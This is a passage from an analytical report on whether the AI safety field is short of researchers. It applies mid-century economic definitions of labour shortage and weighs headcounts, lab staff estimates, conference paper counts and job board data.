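# Is the AI safety field short of researchers? The evidence from headcounts, job postings, employers and applicants

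## What counts as a shortage, and who counts as a safety researcher

AI safety is work meant to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence systems. It includes both technical research and policy work. A central part of the technical research is alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The field is small and young, and for about a decade its members have argued over whether it lacks researchers, the money to pay them, or jobs for people who want to join.

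Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), do much of the hiring. Nonprofits and governments do the rest. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, in particular how long a task they can finish on their own. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models and researches their risks. MATS runs a research fellowship, a paid programme lasting weeks or months in which newcomers do safety research under a mentor. 80,000 Hours gives careers advice and keeps a job board. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is one of the main funders of safety work outside the labs.

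In 2026, AI safety employers say they cannot find the researchers they want, while research fellowships turn away most applicants. Whether these conflict depends on what "shortage" means, a question American economists had to sort out in the 1950s amid complaints of a shortage of engineers.

### Three senses of "shortage"

In *Demand and Supply*, Blank and Stigler (1957) noted that people in the engineering debate seldom defined "shortage", and distinguished three uses of the word.

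The simplest kind of shortage is one at the going wage. Employers want to hire more people at current pay than are willing to take the jobs, so posts stay empty. This normally ends on its own: employers raise pay, more people become willing to take the jobs, and some employers decide they can manage with fewer staff. The shortage lasts only if something holds pay down, as wage controls did during the Second World War.

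A need-based shortage exists when fewer people do the work than some social goal requires. Blank and Stigler's examples of such goals were having enough engineers to fight a major war in a particular way, or ten per cent more than a hostile power is believed to have. They dropped the idea because nobody agreed on the goal and they had no way to construct one. Arrow and Capron (1959) argued in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises* that people who claim this kind of shortage really think employers should want more engineers than they do, which is a shortage of demand.

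In the remaining sense, a shortage occurs when the number of workers grows more slowly than the number employers would hire at recent salaries. Salaries then rise, and less well trained people take over some of the work. Blank and Stigler thought this the most natural meaning in a free labour market. It also has the advantage of being testable, by checking whether pay in the occupation is rising relative to pay elsewhere.

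Blank and Stigler found no evidence of a substantial shortage of engineers, a conclusion they expected many readers to find surprising or plain wrong. Relative to the average earnings of all employees, engineers' salaries were about a third lower in the early 1950s than in 1929. This trend reversed slightly after the Korean War began, but from 1950 to 1956 starting salaries rose 51.5 per cent for engineering graduates, compared with 49.4 per cent for graduates in all fields.

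Arrow and Capron explained how vacancies can persist in a market that is working. In a dynamic shortage, demand keeps growing faster than supply and pay can adjust, so posts stay open even while pay rises. Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, gives the mathematics. Let *X* be the shortage, meaning the number of people employers would hire at current pay minus the number willing to work for it. Pay *p* rises in proportion to the shortage, *dp/dt = kX*, where *k* is the speed at which employers react. If demand jumps once and then stays constant, pay rises until *X* is zero. If demand keeps rising, the shortage grows towards a ceiling and stays there, and pay is always below the level that would clear the market.

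As an invented example, suppose that at unchanged pay demand outgrows supply by 4 posts a year, that each extra $1,000 of salary closes the gap by 0.4 of a post, and that employers raise salaries by $1,000 a year for each vacancy. Vacancies then level off at 10, and salaries end up rising by $10,000 a year. If employers react twice as fast, vacancies level off at 5, but salaries still rise by $10,000 a year. The speed of employers' reactions therefore affects the number of vacancies but not the long-run pace of pay rises, which depends only on supply and demand.

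Arrow's model also shows two ways the pay test can mislead. First, pay rises slowly at first and speeds up as vacancies accumulate, so someone looking only at salaries early in a boom would miss the vacancies. Second, labor markets are linked, because a physicist can do some of an engineer's work and vice versa. Rising demand in one market draws people out of the others, which raises pay even where demand hasn't changed. Pay for safety researchers who can also build commercial AI models will therefore rise when demand for model builders does. So an increase in safety salaries relative to all salaries is weak evidence about safety in particular, and a comparison with machine-learning engineers of similar skill is better.

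The engineers' test is also harder to apply to AI safety. Blank and Stigler trusted salaries as a guide partly because no single employer mattered much. The largest private employer of engineers had only about 2 per cent of them. AI safety has far fewer employers, and some can't set pay freely, since government institutes must follow public pay rules and nonprofits can pay only what their grants allow. Blank and Stigler considered a similar case, in which the Air Force had the right to review defence contractors' salaries. They reasoned that effective pay control would cause a shortage at those employers but not in the market as a whole.

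Alchian, Arrow and Capron (1958), in *An Economic Analysis of the Market for Scientists and Engineers*, suspected that some firms complained of a shortage after losing engineers to competitors whose offers they did not think worth matching. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Edmund Phelps on economic growth and skill shortages*, they compare this to the "servant shortage" of the Second World War, when households that could no longer afford servants found it more comfortable to say that there were none to be had. Their impression was that the most persistent complaints came from firms whose own demand had grown less than their rivals', though they admitted they had no specific evidence for this. A safety nonprofit that loses staff to a frontier lab offering far more money would be in much the same position, with a real vacancy that higher pay might fill.

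Each sense of the word therefore calls for different evidence:

- A shortage at the going wage shows up as posts that stay empty at the pay on offer, although the employer is seriously trying to fill them.
- A dynamic shortage takes several years of data, with vacancies persisting while pay rises faster than in comparable work.
- A need-based shortage rests on a judgement about how much work the problem requires. Vacancies and salaries can't settle it, and the most one can ask is that whoever makes the judgement says what the goal is.

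### Shortage and surplus at once

The 1950s economists mostly asked whether engineers as a group were scarce. In *STEM crisis or STEM surplus?*, Xue and Larson (2015) looked at where American workers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) were scarce. They reviewed the literature and employment statistics, interviewed 18 recruiters, and found shortages in some parts of the STEM job market and surpluses in others.

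Xue and Larson compare the labour market to a set of taxi ranks, one for each combination of discipline, degree level and location. Jobs are the taxis and workers are the passengers. Taxis may be waiting for passengers at the airport while passengers wait for taxis outside a hotel across town. You would learn very little about either place by adding up all the taxis and passengers in the city.

They found only a surplus in universities. They estimated that a typical engineering professor trains 6.9 new PhDs over a career, so if the number of professorships stays constant, about 14 per cent of those PhDs can get one. They found no general crisis in defence work but some persistent gaps, including 800 funded posts for systems engineers and other technical staff that had been open for 90 days or more. One recruiter for start-up companies had dozens of applications from qualified materials scientists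 but could not fill the job because its government funding required a US citizen. Another, at a government research institute, struggled to hire computer scientists with advanced degrees at salaries below those of private firms.

Xue and Larson acknowledge that their sample of eighteen interviews is small, but it doesn't take a large sample to show that a single rule about who qualifies can leave a post empty despite many applicants. In AI safety, that rule is more likely to concern experience than citizenship. If employers want people who have already led a research project, and most applicants have just finished a degree, then most applicants won't qualify.

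### Talent-constrained, funding-constrained

People in AI safety usually argue about whether organisations are "talent-constrained" or "funding-constrained" rather than using the word "shortage". They call an organisation talent-constrained if it would gain more from another good hire than from the money the hire would cost, and funding-constrained if it knows whom it would hire but lacks the money.

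One way to tell these apart is to imagine offering the director a choice between a year's salary in cash and a suitable researcher who will work for a year for free. A director who already has someone in mind can use the cash to hire that person, so the two offers are worth about the same to her, and she lacks money. A director who has searched and found nobody will take the researcher.

A field can be talent-constrained and funding-constrained at the same time, because money and people are often tied to particular projects. Suppose a funder has set aside $3 million for research on detecting deception by AI models and can't find anyone experienced enough to lead it. Meanwhile, three researchers with good records want to work on the mathematical theory of how goals form in AI systems, but no funder thinks that work is promising. The deception project is talent-constrained, while the theory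 project is funding-constrained. The $3 million could go to these researchers only if the funder changed its mind about theory or the researchers learned a different specialty, which might take years.

Even with enough money and applicants, an employer may lack absorptive capacity, the number of newcomers that senior staff can supervise without the work getting worse. A team with one experienced researcher and funds for ten juniors may be right to hire only two. Filling one employer's vacancy also may not ease a shortage across the field, since an institute that hires from another safety organisation leaves a vacancy there.

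### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a safety organisation advertises 5 research posts, receives 1,000 applications, fills 3 of the posts and leaves 2 open. It received 200 applications for each post and hired 0.3 per cent of applicants. Is there a shortage of researchers?

This looks like a shortage at the going wage, since two posts are empty, but it may not be one, depending on why they are empty. If the organisation offered both posts to people who took better-paid jobs instead, the problem may be its salaries. If it made no further offers because only three applicants could do the work, there are too few suitable people, at least among those who applied. If it found twenty suitable people but is holding out for somebody exceptional, or has nobody free to supervise a fourth recruit, it is hard to call the result a shortage of researchers. How long the posts have been open also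 matters, because employers and job seekers take time to find each other. Some vacancies and some unplaced applicants will therefore coexist in any market, and, as *Edmund Phelps on economic growth and skill shortages* argues, their coexistence is not evidence of either shortage or surplus.

A single hiring round can't show whether there is a dynamic shortage. Suppose the organisation had left posts unfilled in each of the past three years while raising pay by 15 per cent a year, and pay for comparable machine-learning engineers had risen by 5 per cent. That would fit a dynamic shortage well. If the organisation had instead kept pay flat over those three years, the unfilled posts would fit an employer that was unable or unwilling to compete.

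The figures don't measure how many researchers are needed. If someone judges that the problem requires 50 researchers, then 47 are missing, but there are open posts for only 2 of them. There are no jobs for the other 45, a situation Arrow and Capron called a shortage of demand.

The 1,000 applications do not necessarily mean that 1,000 people are available for safety work. Many of the applicants will have applied to other organisations as well, so adding up the applications at ten employers could count the same person ten times. The number also doesn't show how many applicants were close to good enough, which could be 4 or 100.

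### Where the field begins and ends

All of this depends on being able to tell who is a safety researcher. The category has no clear boundary, and where one draws it can greatly change a headcount or a vacancy count.

Alignment research is the narrow core of AI safety, but even here some work is hard to classify. An engineer who trains a chatbot to follow instructions is making an AI system do what its users intend, and is also improving a commercial product. Some people would count that as alignment research and others would call it ordinary development.

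Wider technical safety also includes work that reduces the danger from AI systems without necessarily changing their goals. Examples are tests for dangerous abilities, interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and control (safeguards meant to hold even if a model works against them). AI security protects models from theft and tampering, and deals with their use in cyberattacks. Many people in this field come from computer security and may never have thought of themselves as part of AI safety.

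Product trust and safety is a separate field, whose staff deal with fraud, harassment, illegal images and other abuse of a company's services. Internet companies employed people to do this long before worry about advanced AI was common. Their job titles often contain the word "safety", so a careless keyword search will include them. Policy work covers law, standards and the design of institutions. It belongs to AI safety in the broad sense, but a surplus of policy applicants would not help fill an interpretability post.

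Counts of engineers have also depended on the definition used. *A General View of the Technological Professions* (Blank and Stigler, 1957) reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the professional societies put the number of American engineers in 1950 at about 400,000, while the census counted 540,000. The societies required either an approved degree and four years of increasingly important experience, or ten years of such experience. The census was less strict. Blank and Stigler thought either definition was usable if applied consistently, but they preferred the census definition for studying supply and demand. Employers' own figures came closer to it, and the stricter rule excluded some very able people. Under that rule, a gifted graduate with three years' experience would not count as an engineer, while a mediocre one with five years could.

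A poor count can also make a forecast inaccurate. In 1949 the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that there had been 350,000 engineers in 1948 and predicted 450,000 for 1960. On a roughly comparable basis, there were already about 475,000 in 1950. Blank and Stigler explain in *Demand and Supply* that the forecast was wrong partly because the starting figure was much too low.

Between 1940 and 1950, about 333,000 people entered engineering, but engineering schools produced only 192,100 graduates, or 58 per cent of that number. Blank and Stigler infer that many of the others learned the work on the job. People can also enter AI safety without a fellowship. For example, a machine-learning engineer who moves from a product team to a safety team at the same lab adds to the supply of safety researchers but would not appear in fellowship records.

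## Counts of people working on AI safety

No census covers AI safety researchers. The most widely quoted figures come from Stephen McAleese, who posted counts of the field online, with about 400 people in 2022 and about 1,100 in September 2025.

### How McAleese counted

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) defines AI safety as work that reduces existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. This excludes work on self-driving cars or biased algorithms. McAleese listed the organisations doing such safety work and estimated how many researchers each had in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time researchers count as one. He used an organisation's web page if it named its researchers. Otherwise he asked people who worked there, counted the people named on its safety papers, or looked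 at LinkedIn.

His best guesses add up to 277 technical researchers and 86 others, which he rounded to 300 and 100. He also made low and high guesses for each organisation, which add up to 99 and 558 for technical researchers. That range is probably too wide for the organisations on his list, since the true total could be near 99 only if his best guesses were too high for almost every organisation. But it leaves out organisations he had never heard of.

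About 80 of the 277 belonged to no organisation on the list. McAleese found them by taking everyone who had posted in the previous six months on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical alignment research, and removing those he had already counted. He did this after a commenter pointed out that he had originally counted people twice, because many of the forum's leading authors worked at organisations elsewhere in the table.

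For the 2025 count, he searched for organisations using Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes reports, then visited their websites himself. He estimated each organisation's FTEs from its staff page, LinkedIn and published work, and called the result an intuitive guess. He reported 620 technical FTEs at 68 active organisations, plus 489 non-technical FTEs at 45 organisations working on policy, governance and advocacy. The largest technical counts were 50 at the UK AI Security Institute, 40 each at Anthropic and Apart Research (a nonprofit that runs research hackathons), 31 at METR and 30 at Google DeepMind.

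McAleese also estimated how fast the field was growing, but he had no staff figures for earlier years. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation had grown linearly from zero staff at its founding to its present size, and in 2025 that it had always been its present size. Both times he added up the organisations' staff for each year and fitted an exponential curve. The 2022 method gave growth in technical researchers of 28 per cent a year, and the 2025 method gave 21 per cent.

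The slower growth rate is probably an artefact of the newer model counting too many researchers in the early years. Because DeepMind began in 2010, the model gives it 30 safety researchers that year, the same as in 2025. One commenter remembered at most 30 people in the whole field in 2015, compared with about 50 in the model, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high.

Comparing the two counts directly avoids this problem. The count of technical researchers rose from about 300 (277 before rounding) to 620 in three years, which is growth of 27 to 31 per cent a year. However, some of the increase comes from groups that McAleese missed the first time. The Stanford Center for AI Safety and the university groups of Sharon Li, Yaodong Yang and Dawn Song contribute 45 FTEs to the 2025 total. By his own dates all four existed in 2022, but none is on the 2022 list. Without them, growth falls to between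 24 and 28 per cent a year. He may have missed others, so a rate in the low or middle twenties seems about right.

The 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, which McAleese reports was off by 22 per cent. The error came mostly from the model's low starting point rather than its growth rate. His fitted curve gave about 200 for 2022, well below the 277 people he had just counted. If he had started from 277 and applied the same growth of 28 per cent a year, he would have predicted 581.

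About eighteen months after the 2022 post, he made a similar calculation for the whole field on the forum thread *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*. He multiplied 400 by 1.28 to the power of 1.5 and got about 580 people. He suspected academia had grown faster than the new safety organisations, in which case the real number could be much higher.

### Who is missing, and who shouldn't be there

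The first complaint about the 2025 count was also about academia. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley objected that McAleese had counted only people at AI safety organisations, which left out others who work on AI safety. Some academics work on little besides AI safety but never use the label. McAleese's count was low even for the researcher's own centre, which does use the label. It listed 10 FTEs there, and the researcher would have said 18.

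McAleese accepted the point about labels. He said he was using staff at safety organisations as a proxy for the size of the field. He gave the example of someone who considers himself a language-model researcher and splits his time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods. The count excludes this person. He said he might add an "other" category.

The same commenter noticed that many Chinese groups were missing. The technical list has one group at a Chinese university, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with 10 FTEs. McAleese said he had listed what he could find and asked for names to add.

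The lists also overcount in places. The non-technical list includes 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, which also works on AI ethics and the humanities. Someone who works there said that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerns the risks of very advanced AI. McAleese replied that he had tried to guess the relevant fraction of each organisation and might have guessed too high. The technical list includes 48 FTEs at MATS, the Constellation research centre and the London Initiative for Safe AI, though their staff spend much of their time running programmes and offices for other people's research.

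Apart Research is on the technical list twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. A commenter asked whether the larger figure included hackathon volunteers, but McAleese said it was a mistake. Removing the entry with 10 FTEs lowers the technical total to 610, and removing the one with 40 lowers it to 580. The version of the post on the website LessWrong gives 604.

One reader compared the two posts and argued that McAleese was probably still missing many researchers. In 2022 he had estimated that there were fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but in the later post he raised that estimate to more than 100. Because he kept finding people who had been in the field for years, the reader thought the true figure might be 50 to 100 per cent higher than his latest count.

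McAleese said that he had found more organisations, but that the change of model also raised the figures for the early years. The model change had a large effect. The 2016 figure includes OpenAI and David Krueger's research group at their 2025 size of 15 FTEs each, and DeepMind at its 30, so these three alone add 60. The upward revision is therefore poor evidence for an undercount of that size. The complaints from academics are better evidence, although they don't include a number.

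### The 80,000 Hours estimates

80,000 Hours has published its own figures since 2022, starting with an estimate of 300 people. Benjamin Todd, one of its founders, wrote on Twitter in 2022 that there were about ten technical safety groups with about ten researchers each, so 100 in all. He told McAleese that this figure was off the top of his head and missed a year of growth. In an introduction to effective altruism, he gave 300, which he thought was more likely to be too high than too low. A commenter on *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* traced both estimates of 300 to AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field, so their agreement is little evidence that the number is right.

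Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI*, raised the 80,000 Hours estimate to 400, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 200 to 1,000. He had made three separate estimates, each with its own 90 per cent interval:

| Starting point | Technical FTEs | Governance and strategy FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch database | 196 (76 to 536) | 151 (51 to 359) |
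| An estimate by Gavin Leech, including university research | 580 (125 to 1,848) | 100 (48 to 268) |
| McAleese's 2022 list | 267 (110 to 552) | 81 (36 to 193) |

Hilton combined the three figures using a geometric mean. For technical work that gives (196 × 580 × 267)^(1/3), or about 312, and for governance about 107. He said the increase from 300 to 400 reflected a better estimate, not sudden growth in the field. His estimate can't serve as a check on McAleese's because it uses McAleese's list as one of its three inputs.

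Leech's estimate of the number of technical researchers, which includes a guess at how much of academic computer science is relevant, is more than twice as high as either of the others. The intervals overlap heavily, so the difference isn't conclusive, but it fits what the academics told McAleese.

Hilton's count also depended on whom he included. In *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working*, another posting of the same estimate, he explains that he left out people who were still learning the skills they would need. He counted support staff and others in "complementary roles" separately, at around 800, but that figure is very uncertain, with an interval of 2 to 2,357.

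By 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* put the number of people working on major AI risks at "a few thousand", not all of them concerned with AI systems that seek power. It also cites the figure of 1,100, which it calls a likely undercount because it covers only organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety. The "few thousand" estimate uses a looser category than Hilton's, so the change from 400 to a few thousand doesn't show growth.

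There doesn't seem to be a newer headcount of the whole field. In September 2026, 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* still cited the year-old figure of 1,100, alongside its own estimate of a few thousand.

### Safety staff at the frontier labs

McAleese's least certain entries are for the frontier labs. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, tried to get better figures in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), which Mint reprinted. She asked the labs for staff figures, and when they declined she turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London. According to her column, the firm crawled LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources. It identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, which together had an estimated 11,000 employees or more. Of these 373 people,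 119 were at Anthropic. Olson gave no separate figures for the other three labs.

Glass.ai used a broad definition of AI safety work. It counted people who work on alignment, people who keep AI systems secure, and people who try to stop chatbots from driving users into psychosis. It also searched among staff with uninformative titles such as "member of technical staff", and it included safety fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. Including bug bounty participants in a count of full-time staff is odd, since they are often outsiders.

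OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but again declined to give their own figures. Anthropic said that safety was part of every key team's work, and that 119 "materially understates" the number of its staff whose day job is reducing AI risk. OpenAI said it had large and growing safety teams, and Google DeepMind said it had an extensive team across the company. xAI didn't reply.

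The labs may well be right that the count was too low. A crawl of public sources can't show what a "member of technical staff" with a bare LinkedIn profile works on, and Olson herself wrote that it probably missed people. But the labs know who works for them, and any of them could have published a number using its own definition. Without one, there is no way to tell whether Anthropic meant 150 people or 500.

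Six months earlier, McAleese listed 85 technical FTEs at three of the labs: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. He also listed 20 non-technical FTEs at OpenAI and DeepMind, but he didn't include xAI. Glass.ai found about three times as many safety staff as he did at Anthropic, and about four times as many at the other labs (254 people to his 65).

Growth over the six months explains little of the difference. At the rates McAleese estimated for the field, Anthropic's safety staff would have gone from 40 to 44 or 45 in that time. Reaching 119 would have required it to nearly triple.

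McAleese's method may partly explain his low figures. When a reader said that the figures for Anthropic and DeepMind looked surprisingly small, McAleese replied that he had worked partly from the labs' research agendas and publications, and had counted teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability. He conceded that his figures could be too low, because the labs had grown fast and might have many people who work on safety some of the time. Another reader thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, while McAleese's figure was 30.

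If his estimate for Anthropic was too low by the same proportion, the right figure for September 2025 would be 53. If the company's safety staff was also doubling every year, it would have had 75 technical safety researchers by March 2026. The other 44 people in the Glass.ai figure could then be security engineers, policy staff, people protecting vulnerable users, and temporary fellows. These assumptions are invented, but none is far-fetched, and together they would explain the whole difference between the two estimates for Anthropic. OpenAI is harder to judge because the published Glass.ai estimate doesn't show how many of the 254 people work there.

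Glass.ai counts 373 people at these companies, more than three times McAleese's 105. Using its figure would raise his total for the field by only about a quarter, from about 1,100 to just under 1,400. The count of university researchers could change the total much more.

### Counting papers instead

Papers are easier to find than people, and a search for them includes work by researchers whose employers don't call themselves safety organisations. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, trained a machine-learning model to identify safety articles in a very large collection of academic literature. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* (2025) reports that there were about 45,000 such articles from 2018 to 2023 and that safety research grew by 312 per cent over the period. Safety articles still made up only about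 2 per cent of all AI research, because the rest of the field was growing too.

The few hundred people on McAleese's 2022 list clearly did not write all 45,000 articles. ETO deliberately used a very broad definition, and warns that its model sometimes selects articles that don't belong. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* explains that there was no accepted standard, so staff wrote a definition and refined it by repeatedly testing it on real articles.

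ETO has since moved the data forward a year, to 2019 to 2024, according to its *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. The breakdown in ETO's *AI safety* shows that the count covers a broad range of research. Robert Bosch, the German engineering company, is among the ten companies with the most safety articles, with 93. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is in the top ten, although the tenth company has only 76 articles. Because the count ranks Bosch above both, it is of little use for judging how many alignment researchers there are.

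Authors at Chinese organisations contributed to 6,772 of the articles in ETO's count, and authors at American ones to 11,829. Chinese output grew by 365 per cent over the period, while American output grew by 66 per cent. ETO covers only articles in English, so the Chinese figure is if anything too low. McAleese's list has only one Chinese university group on its technical side, so it is surely incomplete, even if most of these articles would not meet its definition.

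*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) gives a narrower count, covering every paper accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the main machine-learning conferences. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract, separating work on frontier AI safety and misalignment from work on fairness, on truthfulness and reliability, or on general capabilities. It classified 2,328 of the 55,794 papers as safety papers.

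| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (before NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Between 2022 and 2025, the number of safety papers at these conferences rose about fifteenfold, while McAleese's count of technical researchers roughly doubled. Some of the difference may be because safety organisations now send more of their work to conferences, and some because authors now describe as safety work what they would once have called something else.

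Most of the growth, though, comes from people outside the organisations McAleese would list. The compilers searched the full text of the papers for links to known safety organisations, fellowships and funders. They found such links in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 they could retrieve from 2026. They estimate that they missed about a tenth of the affiliations, far too few to change this conclusion.

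That leaves 804 papers in 2026 with no known link. Nobody knows how much work went into each, and the number of papers doesn't give the number of people, since most papers have several authors and many authors write several papers. If each paper took one person half a year, they would represent about 400 FTEs, or roughly two-thirds of McAleese's technical total. Many of these authors are presumably doctoral students who will write their next paper about something else. They belong in the supply of safety researchers only if a safety employer would hire them, which is impossible to tell from a list of titles.

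Conference papers also give a lopsided view of what safety researchers do. Of the 2,328 papers, 657 are on interpretability and only 9 are on control, which several well-known safety groups specialise in. Much safety research appears only as preprints, reports and blog posts. Paper counts are also a poor guide to how many researchers each lab has. OpenAI has authors on 74 of the papers and Anthropic on 51, but by McAleese's count Anthropic has more than twice as many technical researchers as OpenAI.

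In contrast to the conference count, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that research on safety and reliability is highly concentrated in a handful of AI companies. This finding is based partly on papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own websites, which probably include work that never went to a conference, and the paper also considers how influential the research is. Both findings may be right, because a small group of lab researchers could write the most influential work while hundreds of academics write most of the conference papers.

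### The argument from ratios

People rarely quote these numbers on their own. Olson compared 373 safety staff with 11,000 employees, about 3.4 per cent, and likened the investment in safety roles to a rounding error. In his 2022 thread, Todd compared his figure of 100 safety researchers with more than 100,000 people working on AI capabilities. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* used McAleese's figure of 300 to argue that alignment research was not on track. 80,000 Hours points out that the Nature Conservancy alone has 3,000 to 4,000 employees and the World Health Organization more than 8,000.

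The ratios depend heavily on who is counted in the denominator. If a lab with 100 safety researchers among 2,000 employees hires 2,000 salespeople, the share of its staff working on safety falls from 5 to 2.5 per cent, even though the number of safety researchers is the same. A comparison with the people who make the models more capable would be more informative, but it is hard to decide who belongs in that group. McAleese thought Todd's figure of 100,000 was far too high, because McAleese would count only people who advance the state of the art.

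A small share of staff doesn't necessarily mean that little gets done, either. Olson mentions that a core team of roughly a dozen, in a company of about 4,000, did most of the protein-folding work at DeepMind that led to a Nobel Prize. She meant it as an example of a small effort that earned a company outsized praise, but it is just as good an example of a dozen people being enough to do most of the work on a major result.

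The ratios can support a claim of need-based shortage, but they don't show how many people would be enough. In the discussion of the 2025 count, one commenter cited the United Kingdom's 690,900 full-time equivalent green jobs. Someone replied with two extremes, the Apollo programme with about 400,000 people and the law of universal gravitation with one. They also suggested, based on a few historical projects, that several thousand capable people can make progress on a major technical problem.

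Whether the field would meet a goal of several thousand people depends on which count is used. McAleese's figure of 1,100 falls well short. 80,000 Hours estimates a few thousand, which might already be enough to meet the goal, although it thinks the problem warrants far more people than that. Both figures include policy staff, who would not count towards a target for technical researchers.

These counts don't show whether employers have jobs they can't fill. Anthropic could have 119 safety staff because it looked for 200 and found only 119 it wanted, or because it chose to pay for only 119. The ratio would be the same in both cases. In the second case, training more researchers would not add anyone to Anthropic's safety teams until the company decided to hire more.

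## Job postings and advertised pay

Headcounts cover people who already have jobs in AI safety. Job postings show which jobs employers are trying to fill, and often what they will pay, so they are more direct evidence of whether there is a shortage at the going wage. The 80,000 Hours job board carried 3,654 postings in AI safety and security from 540 organisations between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026.

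### Which jobs reach the 80,000 Hours board

Staff at 80,000 Hours choose which jobs to list on its job board. In 2019 they reviewed 20,000 listings across all the problems they cover and posted 1,000. According to 80,000 Hours, the board is for publicly advertised vacancies that either help solve a major problem or let someone build the skills, connections and credentials to do so later. A job on the safety list may therefore prepare someone for safety work without involving any.

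Staff also tag each posting with the main skills it requires. Of the 3,654 postings, 1,571 (43 per cent) have the research tag, 24 per cent have policy, 21 per cent software engineering and 19 per cent information security. The shares of all the tags add up to well over 100 per cent, because some postings have two or three. The mix depends heavily on the employer:

| Employers | Postings | Share with research tag | Most common other tag |
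|---|---|---|---|
| AI labs | 645 | 37% | Information security, 49% |
| Nonprofits | 440 | 47% | Policy, 30% |
| Public institutions | 386 | 48% | Policy, 55% |
| Universities | 229 | 86% | Policy, 22% |

The other 1,954 postings came from employers outside these groups, many of them small companies, and 38 per cent of these postings have the research tag. The grouping is rough because an employer counts as a university if its name contains a word like "university" or "college", and the 53 nonprofits may not include some lesser-known ones.

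The "research" tag also covers more than alignment research, and no tag separates alignment research from the rest. Of the 1,571 research postings, 414 have the policy tag too, so about a quarter are probably jobs for people who study laws and institutions. The other 1,157 are a little under a third of all postings on the board, and some of these will be in fields such as computer security.

The labs in the table are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. They placed 18 per cent of all the postings but 46 per cent of those that require information security. A shortage of people to protect a lab's models would be a serious problem, but training more alignment researchers wouldn't solve it. Anthropic placed 253 of the six labs' 645 postings. About 39 per cent of Anthropic's postings have the research tag, or roughly 99 in three years.

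Public-sector postings are even more concentrated in one employer, the UK AI Security Institute, which placed 215 of the 386. A third of its postings require software engineering, compared with 12 per cent elsewhere in the public sector, and 54 per cent have the research tag, compared with 40 per cent. Three-quarters of the jobs at the other public institutions are tagged as policy, so anyone looking for technical safety work in government would find most of it at the institute.

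Many jobs never reach the board because some organisations fill them through closed hiring rounds. Brenton, who works at 80,000 Hours, has said that the board also misses many opportunities at early-stage organisations and roles that people design for themselves. These gaps matter most for senior researchers. Among 349 leadership postings, with titles such as director, head or founder, only 30 have the research tag, though this group would not include a job called "research lead". Organisations may not want researchers in these positions, or they may find their research leaders privately, through people they already know.

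### The trend since 2023

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* reported an average of 63 AI-related jobs a month in 2023 and 105 a month in 2024, an increase of 67 per cent. Nearly all of the rise came during 2023. The number levelled off in 2024, then reached a record in January 2025.

The three-year total allows a rough estimate of postings after 2024. At the 2023 and 2024 averages, the board would have carried about 1,900 to 2,000 postings from mid-March 2023 to the end of 2024. That leaves 1,650 to 1,750 for the roughly fourteen months to 9 March 2026, or around 115 to 125 a month. If the two sources count jobs the same way, growth slowed to about 10 to 20 per cent after 2024.

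Even that much growth may not reflect more hiring. 80,000 Hours says its staff have got better at finding jobs over the years, which would raise the number listed. Conor Barnes, who works on the board, explained that staff select roles for someone who expects AI to transform the world in the coming years. The number would also change if they applied this test more strictly, or more generously to stepping-stone jobs.

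The board may also over-represent nonprofits, which were its most common type of employer for most of 2023 and 2024. 80,000 Hours says it may be better at spotting nonprofit jobs because it is a nonprofit that works closely with others. In the year before its review, it posted fewer safety-relevant jobs at OpenAI and more at Google DeepMind, but it doesn't explain either change.

### How much experience employers ask for

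Most of the AI jobs in the 2025 review were for people with one to four years of experience (which 80,000 Hours calls junior) or five to nine years (mid-career). These two groups also grew the most. Fewer jobs were entry-level or senior (ten years or more), although the number of senior jobs had risen a little since early 2023. 80,000 Hours warns that its job board may understate demand for senior people, because employers in its network often say they would love to hire someone with decades of experience but may not advertise the job.

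A smaller, more recent sample was less favourable to beginners. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers all 69 jobs open at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026, taken from the organisations' own hiring systems. Only 6 per cent, or about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers, while 46 per cent had an explicitly senior title. A job counted as early-career if its title included a word such as "intern", "fellow" or "junior", or if its stated minimum experience was two years or less.

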